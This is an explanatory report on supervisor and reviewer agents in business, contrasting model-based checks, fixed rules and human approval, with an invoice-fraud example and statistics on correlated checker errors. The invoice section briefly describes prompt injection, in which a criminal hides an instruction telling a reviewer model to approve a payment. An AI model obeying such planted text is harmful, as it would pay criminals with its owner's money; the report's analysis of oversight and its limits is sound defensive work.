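# Supervisor agents in business, and how far one AI model can be trusted to check another in high-risk decisions

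## What supervisor agents do and what makes a decision high-risk

A supervisor agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called worker agents, and combines or judges their results. Companies build teams of these agents for work that crosses several departments or software systems, such as settling insurance claims, investigating security alerts or paying suppliers. Much of this work does little harm if it goes wrong, because someone can correct a bad draft. But some of it ends in an action with consequences, such as transferring money or refusing someone a loan. Before a company lets agents take such actions, it has to decide who or what checks them. One option is a second AI model. Whether that is a good option depends on what the second model has to check and what information it receives.

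### How an agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can write an answer but cannot change anything in a company's records. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product and engineering teams, lists a model, tools, and instructions as the three components of an agent.

A tool is a function that ordinary software can run, such as looking up a customer, sending an email or entering a payment. The developer gives the model a description of each tool. To use one, the model outputs a request with the details filled in, such as the amount and the account for a payment. The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. This loop continues until the model returns a final answer, something fails, or the program reaches a limit on the number of turns. If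 an old system has no such connection, an agent can operate its screens much as a clerk would. OpenAI's definition of an agent excludes simple chatbots because the model in them does not control the course of the work.

A model's request for an action is separate from the action's execution. After the model requests a payment and before the bank receives the request, other software can inspect, hold or refuse it. Anything meant to stop a bad action has to work in that interval.

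Unlike most business software, agents can also produce different outputs from the same input. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for comparing repeated runs of agent teams, built because the same agent may complete a task in one run and fail it in the next. Outputs vary mainly because a language model computes probabilities for the possible next tokens, and the program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A developer can turn off this random choice by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, so that the program always picks the most probable token.

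Even then the answers can differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds. This can slightly change the probabilities the model calculates for each token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the model may choose a different one, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

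The company's engineers sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers switched to arithmetic routines that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the better version of them, compared with 26 seconds before.

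Both birthplaces are true of Feynman, so the variation did no harm there. It would matter more if the two tokens were "approve" and "reject". A company can get repeatable output, at least if it runs the model itself, but that output can still be wrong. A model that misreads an invoice would misread it the same way every time, and a trivial change in the invoice's wording could still change the verdict.

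### Four jobs that share a name

People use "supervision" for at least four jobs in an agent team: routing work to the right agent, judging finished work, approving an action before it runs, and monitoring what happened afterwards.

Developers' documents describe routing more fully than any other supervisor job. *Designing Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Liu, Rotta and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's work with business customers, includes a supervisor agent as an optional component for systems that have grown large. The supervisor receives a task, breaks it down, delegates the pieces, monitors progress and aggregates the results. These duties don't include checking whether a worker's result is correct or approving an action before a worker takes it. Monitoring progress comes closest, but it means tracking which steps have finished. The paper also lists resilience as a benefit, because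 the supervisor can retry a task or send it elsewhere when an agent fails. This helps when an agent crashes, but a complete, tidy and wrong answer would not trigger a retry.

An example from OpenAI shows how little routing requires. A manager agent receives a request to translate "hello" into Spanish, French and Italian, calls three specialised agents and combines their answers. The manager only has to find the word "Italian" in the request to send work to the Italian agent, but it would have to know Italian to judge the result. Most language models do know Italian, so the gap between what routing and judging require is small in this case. It is much wider when the correctness of the work depends on a fact outside the text, such as whether a delivery arrived.

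Judging finished work means comparing it with a source document, a specification or a recalculation. Approving an action also means deciding whether this agent may take it now. For example, a payment can be wrong even when the invoice is genuine and correctly matched, because the company already paid it last week. Approval also has to come before the action. In OpenAI's software kit for agents, checks run alongside the agent by default and interrupt it when they find a breach. This saves time when the agent is drafting text, but a payment could go through before the check finishes.

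Monitoring means reviewing the record of what agents have done. It can lead to a correction or a better rule, but it happens too late to prevent the actions it finds.

Some vendors now sell the last three jobs under one label. Gartner (2025), an analyst firm, divides what it calls guardian agents into reviewers, which check content; monitors, which track actions for later follow-up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions during operation. It rightly leaves out routing. The categories come from a market forecast that does not measure how many errors such products catch. Gartner's description also covers both AI-based and deterministic evaluation, so a buyer cannot tell from the label alone whether a model's judgement or a fixed rule is checking an agent's work.

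### Three kinds of safeguard

That difference matters because the two work on different material and fail in different ways. A person is a third safeguard and differs from both.

A reviewer model judges another model's output or proposed action. It receives documents, any records the developer has connected, and perhaps the other model's explanation, and it returns a verdict. The arrangement is model-based oversight if that verdict decides whether the work or action passes. This kind of oversight is attractive because it can flag problems nobody wrote a rule for. In OpenAI's example of payment fraud, a traditional rules engine checks transactions against preset criteria, whereas a model can weigh context and flag a suspicious transaction that breaks no rule. But a model that reads free text can also be influenced by it. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes prompt injection, an attack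 in which someone plants content in a document or message to override the AI's instructions.

A deterministic control is a rule, such as a payment limit or a list of approved accounts, that ordinary software enforces with the same answer every time for the same input. It checks particular fields (the amount, the account number, the identity of the agent making the request) and ignores any accompanying explanation. Companies with many rules can put them in a policy engine, software outside the agent that tests each requested action and allows or refuses it. A deterministic control stops only what the people who wrote it foresaw and could express in the available fields, and it lets everything else through.

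Human approval is a step at which an action waits until a person accepts or refuses it. The screen may show the approver very little, but they can also phone someone and learn facts that aren't in any of the records. People have limited time and attention, so an approver with two hundred items in the queue will check few of them this way.

### What makes a decision high-risk

A decision is high-risk when an error would be costly, hard to reverse or legally significant for a person. A large payment to the wrong account is costly and often hard to reverse. Refusing a loan may cost the bank almost nothing, but it can change the applicant's legal and financial position. Dismissing an employee can have the same effect on the employee. A wrong drug dose can do irreversible damage, and so can a command that deletes a live customer database without a backup. The European Union's legal category of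 "high-risk AI system" is narrower and depends on lists in the legislation.

OpenAI recommends that developers rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can then trigger a pause for a further check or a handover to a person. OpenAI says that actions such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent's reliability has grown, but it gives no measure of how much confidence is enough.

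Rating the tool is a reasonable start, but the same tool can be much riskier in one use than in another. A €40 payment to an account a company has used for years is much less risky than a €48,000 payment to an account that first appeared in its records yesterday.

Reversibility also affects which job of supervision matters most. Ross Anderson's *Banking and Bookkeeping* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, sums up management control as prevent, detect and recover. Bank cashiers can easily take cash, so banks rely mainly on quick detection, counting the cash every day before the staff go home. A corrupt bank guarantee may come to light only when a borrower defaults, after the money has gone, so banks put more effort into prevention. The equivalent choice for agents is between monitoring their actions afterwards and approving them beforehand.

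### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose a manufacturer receives an invoice for €48,000 from a packaging firm that has supplied it for six years. According to the covering email, the firm has changed banks and wants payment to a new account. Three worker agents handle the invoice under a supervisor agent. The intake agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. The matching agent compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, and all three match. The payment agent prepares the transfer. The supervisor has sent each step to the right agent and received three reports of success.

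The packaging firm may have changed banks, or a criminal may have got into its email and sent a copy of a real invoice with one line changed. The documents could look the same in both cases, but the manufacturer could settle the matter by calling the firm on a number already on file and asking whether the account is theirs.

A reviewer model might well catch this. If it receives the original email and the supplier's payment history, it can detect that the account is new and flag the change of bank details shortly before a large payment as a known warning sign. If it receives only the intake agent's summary, "bank details updated" may appear there as a settled fact. The criminal can also include text aimed at the reviewer, such as a hidden instruction to approve the payment or simply a false statement that the finance department has already confirmed the change. A reviewer that holds every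 payment to a changed account will also delay payments to genuine suppliers.

A deterministic control might compare the account number with the one in the supplier file and hold any payment where the two differ. The wording of the email does not affect that comparison, but a change to the file does. If the intake agent may edit supplier records, it can enter the new account number at step one, and the numbers will match by step three. A second rule could prevent this by requiring a person to release any payment to an account less than 30 days old, but only if someone thought to include it. A payment limit of €50,000 would not stop the €48,000 payment to the criminal, and neither would the rule that the books must balance, because the manufacturer's books still balance after the payment. In 1987 the computer scientist Dave Clark and the accountant Dave Wilson set out a formal model of bookkeeping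 systems, in which only approved procedures may change protected records and each procedure must preserve a property such as balance. As Anderson points out, the model does not ensure that a change is correct, and it does not stop anyone paying cash into the wrong bank account.

A human approver can phone the supplier to check that a change of bank account is genuine, but the approval screen has to show that the account has changed. If it shows only a familiar name, a plausible amount and the word "matched", the approver has no particular reason to call. An approver who calls the number on a fraudulent invoice may reach the criminal instead of the supplier.

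Monitoring would eventually reveal the loss, probably when the real packaging firm asks why it hasn't been paid, but by then the money may be impossible to recover.

### One person prepares, another releases

Businesses have long had one person prepare a payment and another release it. Anderson connects this practice with double-entry bookkeeping, which spread when medieval firms grew too large for the owner's family to supervise and had to hire outside managers. Each transaction was recorded in two books, which different clerks kept in all but the smallest firms, so most frauds required at least two people.

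He distinguishes two versions of the practice. Under dual control, two people authorise the same transaction together, as when a bank requires two managers to issue a letter of guarantee. Under functional separation, several people each do a different part. In corporate purchasing, a line manager decides to buy, a purchasing clerk raises the order, a store clerk records the arrival of the goods, an accounts clerk compares the invoice with the order and the receipt, and an accounts manager signs the cheque. In *Segregation of duties*, New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office gives the rule that employees who create and maintain vendor records should not also process invoices. Applied to the agents in the invoice example, this form of functional separation would remove the intake agent's permission to edit the supplier file. However, the office describes the control as one against internal fraud,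 and the criminal in the example is an outsider. If an honest records clerk believes the email and enters the new account, an honest accounts clerk will pay it.

The agent team is organized like the purchasing department, but the clerks also had separate knowledge and separate reasons to be careful. The store clerk, for example, had seen the boxes, while the matching agent has only a database entry that records their arrival.

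The two-person rule rests on the assumption that the two people err independently, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss a mistake because the first missed it. Accounting researchers had to state this assumption when they began to model internal controls mathematically, and they soon disagreed about it. Vasarhelyi (1980) recounts the dispute in *A Taxonomization of Internal Controls and Errors for Audit Research*. In 1974, Cushing proposed treating controls like the components of a machine and calculating the reliability of the whole from that of the parts. Bodnar objected a year later that controls and errors might not be statistically independent, so multiplying their probabilities might be invalid. In Vasarhelyi's view, Bodnar did not resolve the matter. The researchers' main worry was collusion, since two clerks who have agreed to steal are no check on each other.

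Vasarhelyi adds that each control works against particular kinds of error. Batch totals, which compare the sum of a set of entries before and after processing, catch wrong amounts but do nothing against collusion. Separation of duties helps against collusion but does little to catch wrong amounts. A second control is therefore most useful against the errors that the first is poor at catching.

Honest people can also make the same mistake. Two clerks with the same training, both rushing at the end of the month, may accept the same forged letter without discussing it. Two agents that run on the same language model share far more than a training course, and in the invoice example both would rely on the same email.

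## What surveys and product documents show about use in companies

In December 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, demonstrated a new supervisor agent in Bedrock, its service for building software on AI models. The supervisor ran on the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, as a worker agent whose output it had to judge. AWS's *Introducing multi-agent collaboration capability for Amazon Bedrock (preview)* describes the demonstration in enough detail to follow one request from start to finish.

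### One request, from the user and back

The demonstration team plans social media advertising campaigns. One worker, the content strategist, writes the posts. Another, the engagement predictor, estimates how many people each post will reach and picks a time to publish it. A user asks for a two-week campaign to launch a solar panel, with four posts a week and a set mix of topics. The user supplies the selling points, including 30% higher efficiency.

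The supervisor analyses the request and breaks it down or rephrases it. It then calls the workers, in turn or at the same time, using the developer's short plain-English descriptions of each one. When the replies come back, the supervisor decides whether they solve the problem or more work is needed, and it combines them into one campaign plan. A log shows the developer which agents ran and what each step involved.

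The supervisor judges the work at only one point, after the replies arrive. In the demonstration, its instructions are a single sentence telling it to manage campaigns from concept to execution, with no standard for acceptable work. It can still check that there are eight posts, because the number follows from the request, but it cannot check the efficiency claim, because the agents can consult only templates and statistics about social media. If the claim is false, the error will go into the posts and the final plan.

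AWS lets the developer pass the whole conversation to the workers. This avoids repeated questions, but AWS warns that a complex history might confuse simpler workers, and the demonstration leaves the option off. Without the full conversation, the workers depend on how the supervisor words the task. Suppose a customer asks for a refund unless the replacement has already shipped, and the supervisor passes on only the request for a refund. The refund agent could follow its instructions and still refund a customer whose replacement has already shipped.

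Simple requests can also take a shorter path. *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an AWS user guide, gives the example of a mortgage assistant whose supervisor sorts questions into existing mortgages, new mortgages and everything else. In what AWS calls routing mode, the supervisor sends a simple question to one worker, whose answer goes to the customer without the supervisor judging it. Complex or ambiguous requests still go through the full process. The amount of review therefore depends on how complicated a question looks, which is a poor guide to what is at stake. "Can I skip next month's payment?" is a simple question, but a wrong yes could put the customer in arrears.

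AWS claims that teams of agents have higher success rates and cites "marked improvements" over single agents in its internal tests. Its announcement gives no figures for those tests and no estimate of how often a supervisor agent accepts a faulty reply.

### Progress checks and permissions

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a software kit for developers, includes a supervisor called the Magentic manager. In Microsoft's example, a user wants to know which of three machine-learning models uses the least energy. The manager writes a plan, asks a research agent to find the figures and gives the calculations to a coding agent. It maintains a shared context for the agents and, after each round, checks a running record of the task called the progress ledger. If the agents stall, the manager can reset and write a new plan. At the end, it combines their outputs into an answer.

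According to Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), "everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call." The developer can limit the number of rounds, stalls and resets, which the example sets at ten, three and two. These limits keep a team from running indefinitely, but they don't catch a wrong energy figure from the research agent.

Microsoft offers two kinds of human approval, and the developer has to switch on either one. In the first, the user reviews the manager's plan and either approves it or sends it back with comments. In Microsoft's sample program, pressing Enter without typing anything approves the plan. The user can object to the approach at this stage but can't check the results, which don't exist yet. In the second, the developer marks individual tools as requiring approval, and according to Microsoft, the workflow then waits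 for a person's approval before the tool runs. This second kind is much more useful for payments, because the transfer itself has to wait.

Microsoft's original research system, Magentic-One, had four specialised agents for a specific set of tasks, and Microsoft calls the manager's performance outside that design "untested". It suggests simpler patterns, in which agents run in sequence or in parallel, for workflows that should stay deterministic. Those patterns fix which agents run and when, but each agent's output can still vary.

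The data-software company Databricks relies more on permissions for protection. Its *Use Supervisor Agent to create a coordinated multi-agent system (legacy)* describes a supervisor for up to 50 agents and tools, which again uses written descriptions to delegate work. Users can reach only the agents and data they already have permission to use, and they must approve each web search. Any code the supervisor writes runs in a sandbox with no internet access, where it can read the company's tables but not change them. These restrictions limit the damage a mistaken agent can do, but a sales manager who is allowed to see the sales figures can still receive the wrong total. Databricks tells customers to test whether the supervisor delegates to the right agents, and to improve it with guidelines from their own experts.

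Vendors are already moving new users away from two of these products. AWS announced the general release of its product in March 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock now supports multi-agent collaboration*, 2025) and closed the underlying agent service to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* recommends a newer platform, AgentCore, which supports simple supervisors but requires custom code for full multi-agent collaboration. Databricks also no longer recommends its Supervisor Agent for new systems, and directs developers who want to coordinate several agents in code to another tool.

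A company that writes its own supervisor also has to decide what the supervisor checks, and it may have to build the approval step. AgentCore can pause an agent and return its requested action to the customer's software, but that software has to show the request to a person and send back the answer. The customer's developers therefore decide whether the approver sees, for example, that a supplier's bank account has changed.

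### Why adoption figures disagree

Surveys differ widely on how many companies use agents. The newest large survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* from the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), covers how far organisations had got with agents in each business function. Gartner polled technology leaders during a webinar in 2025. The highest figure comes from the investment firm Team8, as cited in an article that the software vendor Orchid Security contributed to The Hacker News.

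| Survey | Respondents | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 4 May–8 June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Scaling agents in at least one business function | 40% at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, 22% at smaller ones |
| Gartner, 19 May 2025 | 147 chief information officers and IT leaders | Having deployed agents | 28% (24% with less than a dozen, 4% with more) |
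| Team8, 2025, as quoted in The Hacker News | Security chiefs; the article gives no number | Running agents in production | Nearly 70% |

Part of the difference comes from the definition of "agent". McKinsey defined agents in its question as systems that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously. Team8's definition, as quoted by Orchid, was "any system that can answer and act", which would include a simple chatbot that can book an appointment.

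Which stages of use are counted makes as much difference. McKinsey's 40% leaves out large organisations that are still piloting agents (17%) or experimenting with them (16%). Including them raises the share to 73%, slightly above Team8's figure. Gartner's 28% leaves out the half of respondents who were researching or experimenting with agents, and another 17% who planned to deploy them by the end of 2026.

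Even the distinction between a pilot and a product can be unclear. Liu and colleagues describe a team of AI agents from the cybersecurity company ContraForce both as a prototype built in a Microsoft laboratory and as a system that ContraForce provides to security firms.

The respondents differ too. McKinsey weights its answers by each country's share of world economic output, while Gartner polled people who attended its webinar. Even if those 147 people had been a random sample, the margin of error on 28% would be about plus or minus seven percentage points. Respondents in every survey were describing their own employers, and someone in the marketing department may not know what the finance department runs.

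McKinsey's year-on-year trend is probably more informative than a comparison between different surveys. The share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% in its 2025 survey to 40% a year later, while the share of smaller organisations barely changed. *Agentic AI advances* gives the 2025 sample as 1,993. The growth may be narrow within each company, since no single business function exceeded 12% in 2026. IT, knowledge management and software engineering were the most common functions. A bank could therefore count towards the 40% because of agents on its IT help desk, even if its loan officers use none.

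These figures count companies with agents of any kind, including agents that work without a supervisor, and they don't measure how many errors were caught. McKinsey asked whether organisations had determined how and when a person needs to validate a model's output, but a company with a written policy that nobody follows could truthfully answer yes. To measure how well supervision works, researchers would need a set of cases with known errors and a count of how many of those errors the supervisor or the human approver flagged.

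### What developers allow their agents to do

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025. Their main analysis covers the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or in a pilot. They recruited respondents largely through university events, an online course and professional networks, and they caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

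Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent runs for no more than about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. This limits the agents' autonomy, but a step can be anything from a database lookup to a bank transfer. The three agents in the invoice example could read the invoice, match it and pay the criminal in fewer than ten steps.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also set the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's system helps clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatment. Its agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. The agent completes each step by itself but can't change the procedure. Such a system has much less need for a supervisor that plans freely, like Microsoft's Magentic manager.

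Among the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used rules. Respondents could name more than one method. Human review here includes experts who test the system during development as well as people who check its output in use, so the 74% is not the share of actions that a person approves.

Every interviewed team with a model judge also used human reviewers. The judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the rest. This process can miss wrong answers with high scores. If a team samples 5% of its high-scoring responses, each such error has a 95% chance of escaping expert review. The resulting harm depends on how often the judge gives wrong answers high scores, which interviews about working methods can't establish. Pan and colleagues are pursuing direct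 audits of deployed systems as follow-up work.

Even the developers of some agents learn of mistakes late. A compiler and a set of tests can check a coding agent's work within minutes, but the developers of insurance agents may hear of an error only when it has caused a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval. Without quick feedback, it is hard to tell a good reviewer from one that approves almost everything.

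Several teams deal with the problem by limiting what the agent can do. One agent writes bug reports for engineers and can't modify the live system. Another recommends responses to incidents, which engineers carry out. Some agents can write changes only in a sandbox, and the changes must pass rule-based checks before they reach production. Customer-facing systems may follow fixed sequences of actions and require human approval at critical steps. The interviews are anonymous, which probably helped the teams speak frankly about these limits, but outsiders can't check their accounts.

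Public accounts of how named companies use agents tend to come from vendors. Databricks, for example, features the asset manager Franklin Templeton, which combined public fund documents with performance data in an agent for fund analysis. Colin Zimmerman, a lead data scientist there, says that work that would have taken days now takes seconds, and that the firm trusts every insight to be grounded in its data and business logic. He does not say what the agent may decide without a person. Using approved sources reduces the risk of invented figures, but an agent can still take a correct return from an approved document and attach it to the wrong fund.

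A fraud-detection workflow from Microsoft specifies more explicitly which cases need human approval, although it is a worked example and not a customer's system. When the workflow assesses a case as high-risk, it stops and waits for an analyst to approve or reject the recommendation. The analyst provides a real check on those cases, but if a model makes the risk assessment and scores a fraudulent payment as low-risk, the analyst never sees it. A bank that copied this design would need to know what share of fraudulent payments the assessment misses, as well as how good its analysts' decisions are.

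### The market for guardian agents

Gartner expects companies to buy much of this checking as a separate product. In June 2025 it forecast that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030, and that 70% of AI applications would use several agents by 2028. Its analyst Avivah Litan argued that agents communicate too quickly for people to keep up with their errors and with malicious activity. That is a good reason to automate some checks, but it doesn't settle whether a model or a fixed rule should perform them.

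On 25 February 2026, Gartner followed the forecast with a market guide, which Orchid quotes at length in The Hacker News. Orchid sells security software for AI agents, so it has an interest in the market's growth. According to Orchid, Gartner requires a guardian product to make agents' actions visible, evaluate the agents continuously and enforce policy while they run. Gartner also describes deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots", although some advanced organisations already use early versions to supervise agents.

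The guide's main argument is that guardian agents should be independent of the platforms that host the agents they supervise. A cloud provider can supervise agents inside its own service, but it can't see all of the work once an agent calls a tool elsewhere or hands a task to another company's agent. Gartner therefore wants companies to own a neutral layer of guardian agents that covers all their platforms.

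How much such a layer can prevent depends on where it sits. Orchid points out that many standalone products collect logs and are better at observing than intervening. A gateway, a control point for agents' requests, can refuse an action before it happens, but only if the request passes through it. In the invoice example, a gateway between the payment agent and the bank could hold the €48,000 transfer, but it would not stop a payment that an employee's personal agent entered on the bank's website.

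Gartner's argument is strong on coverage but weaker on accuracy, because a guardian from a different vendor can still use the same language model and sources as the agent. A buyer who wants the guardian to catch errors the agent misses would have to ask which model the guardian uses and what information it has that the agent lacks.

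## What probability theory says about adding a checker

Suppose a company's agents make 20,000 decisions a month and 5% of them are wrong. A checker reviews every decision, with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Of the 1,000 errors, it flags 900 and lets 100 through. It also raises false alarms on 380 of the 19,000 correct decisions. Someone then has to deal with 1,280 flags, about 70% of which are real errors.

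That 70% depends on how often the agents make errors. If better agents cut the error rate to 0.5%, the same checker flags 90 errors and 398 correct decisions, so only about 18% of its flags are real errors. With so many false alarms, the person reviewing the flags may start to dismiss them.

*Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), a design for combining unreliable models, expresses the benefit of a checker in odds. Before the check, the odds that a decision is correct are 19 to 1. The checker passes 98% of correct decisions and 10% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 98/10, or 9.8, to about 186 to 1. A second checker of the same quality would multiply them by 9.8 again, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

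### Two checkers and the same error

If two checkers each miss a fraction m of errors, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is m × m. With m = 0.1, 10 of every 1,000 errors get past both.

To allow for dependence, give each checker a score of 1 when it misses an error and 0 when it catches it. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both miss, minus the m² expected under independence. Each score has a variance of m(1 − m). The correlation of the misses, written ρ (rho), is the covariance divided by that variance. Rearranging gives:

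P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so 55 of the 1,000 errors go undetected.

| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Errors that both checkers miss, of 1,000 | Errors that only the second checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Dividing the formula by m gives the chance that the second checker misses an error the first has missed, which is m + ρ(1 − m). For any positive ρ, this is at least ρ. Better checkers have a lower m, but if their misses stay correlated at 0.5, the second will still miss at least half of what gets past the first. Correlation raises the rate of joint misses by the largest factor when the checkers are very good. Two independent checkers that each miss one error in 1,000 would both miss one in a million, but with ρ = 0.1 they would both miss about one in 10,000.

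The second checker also raises false alarms. If either checker can hold a decision and their false alarms are independent, the total rises by roughly 370, from 380 to about 750. The company catches 90 more errors when ρ = 0 and 45 more when ρ = 0.5.

The correlation between two checkers' errors can also be slightly negative, meaning each tends to catch what the other misses. Vasarhelyi pairs batch totals with separation of duties for this purpose. Two copies of the same reviewer model are unlikely to have this effect.

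### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago in N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The idea came from hardware, where a spare part can take over when another wears out. The NASA study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of spare parts does not automatically carry over to software. Hardware parts can wear out independently, but software fails because of mistakes in its design, and two programmers can make the same mistake.

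Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

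Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

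Students at different universities still made the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program failed every time the second did, so it could not have caught any of those 37 errors. Even so, the correlation ρ between the two programs' failures is only 0.4, the highest value possible when one program fails so much more often than the other. A moderate ρ therefore doesn't show that one program would catch any of the other's errors.

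Voting still helped, but the votes failed far more often than they would have if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives an average failure rate of 700 per million for single programs and 40 per million for majority votes of three. The 27 programs' individual failure counts imply that, with independent failures, the rate for votes would have been about 1 per million.

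The *Reply* came out of a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. Avizienis blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that his stricter procedure would have removed most of the faults beforehand. He also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

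Knight and Leveson replied that a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ, and that the UCLA team had published no test of this. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of their critics, had also rejected independence. This is one side's account, but none of the criticisms it quotes is based on a measurement of joint failures. Knight and Leveson had rejected independence only for one small program, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works.

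Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the 200 tests. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two of these programs failed together, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

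Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong support for the method. However, one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419. Voting works well against mistakes peculiar to one program but poorly against mistakes that many programs share. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a broader set of 224 programming problems and found that voting delivered less than half the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently.

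### When every agent reads the same record

Checkers can also miss the same error, even if they reason correctly, when they rely on the same false record. If the intake agent in the invoice example has put the criminal's account number in the supplier file, the matching agent, a reviewer model and the supervisor agent can all check the invoice against that file and approve the payment.

Shared evidence of this kind limits how far extra checkers can reduce the number of missed errors. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 errors depend on false records that every checker trusts, and each checker independently misses 5% of the other 950. One checker misses about 98 errors, two together miss about 52, and three miss just over 50. A fourth checker using the same records would catch almost no more errors, but a phone call to the supplier could expose one of the remaining 50.

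Majority votes have a similar limit. Aksu simulated voters who are each right 60% of the time. When their errors were independent, the majority's reliability approached 100% as the number of voters grew. When the errors had a correlation of 0.05, it levelled off at about 85%, and at 0.2 it levelled off at about 71%. The simulation did not measure any real team of models.

Since thorough checks cost money, a company might save them for cases where its agents disagree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates when this works better than checking cases at random. In the model, nine workers each vote yes or no, and each is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, bad evidence reaches all of them and raises that error rate to 80% or, in a more severe version, 90%. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace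 the majority's verdict. The calculation covers all 512 possible patterns of votes and weights each by its probability.

A close vote here means a split of 5–4 or 6–3. The random rule checks the same share of cases as the close-vote rule, so neither has the advantage of more checks.

| Worker error rate when the evidence is bad | Share of cases checked | Final error rate, checking close votes | Final error rate, checking at random | Share of unanimous votes that are wrong before any check |
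|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.15% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 10.00% |
| 90% | 24.06% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 24.28% |

Without checks, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases in the first version and 11.75% in the second, so both rules help. Random checks help more in the severe version because very misleading evidence tends to make the workers agree on the wrong answer. When the evidence is bad, all nine workers are wrong 39% of the time (0.9⁹), or 3.9% of all cases. When it is good, all nine are right only 13% of the time (0.8⁹), or 12.1% of all cases. Almost a quarter of unanimous votes are therefore wrong, and checking only close votes misses all of them.

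A third rule assigned the verifier to the cases where a check would reduce error most. In the severe version, this meant checking unanimous votes first, and it brought the error rate down to 6.73%. But the rule used the model's own probabilities, which a real company would not know. The company could estimate them by sampling cases at every level of agreement, including unanimous ones, and establishing the right answer for each.

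The benefit also depends on the verifier having better evidence than the workers. If the verifier is always wrong when the evidence is bad, as it might be if it reads the same false record as the workers, checking every case in the first version gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than not checking.

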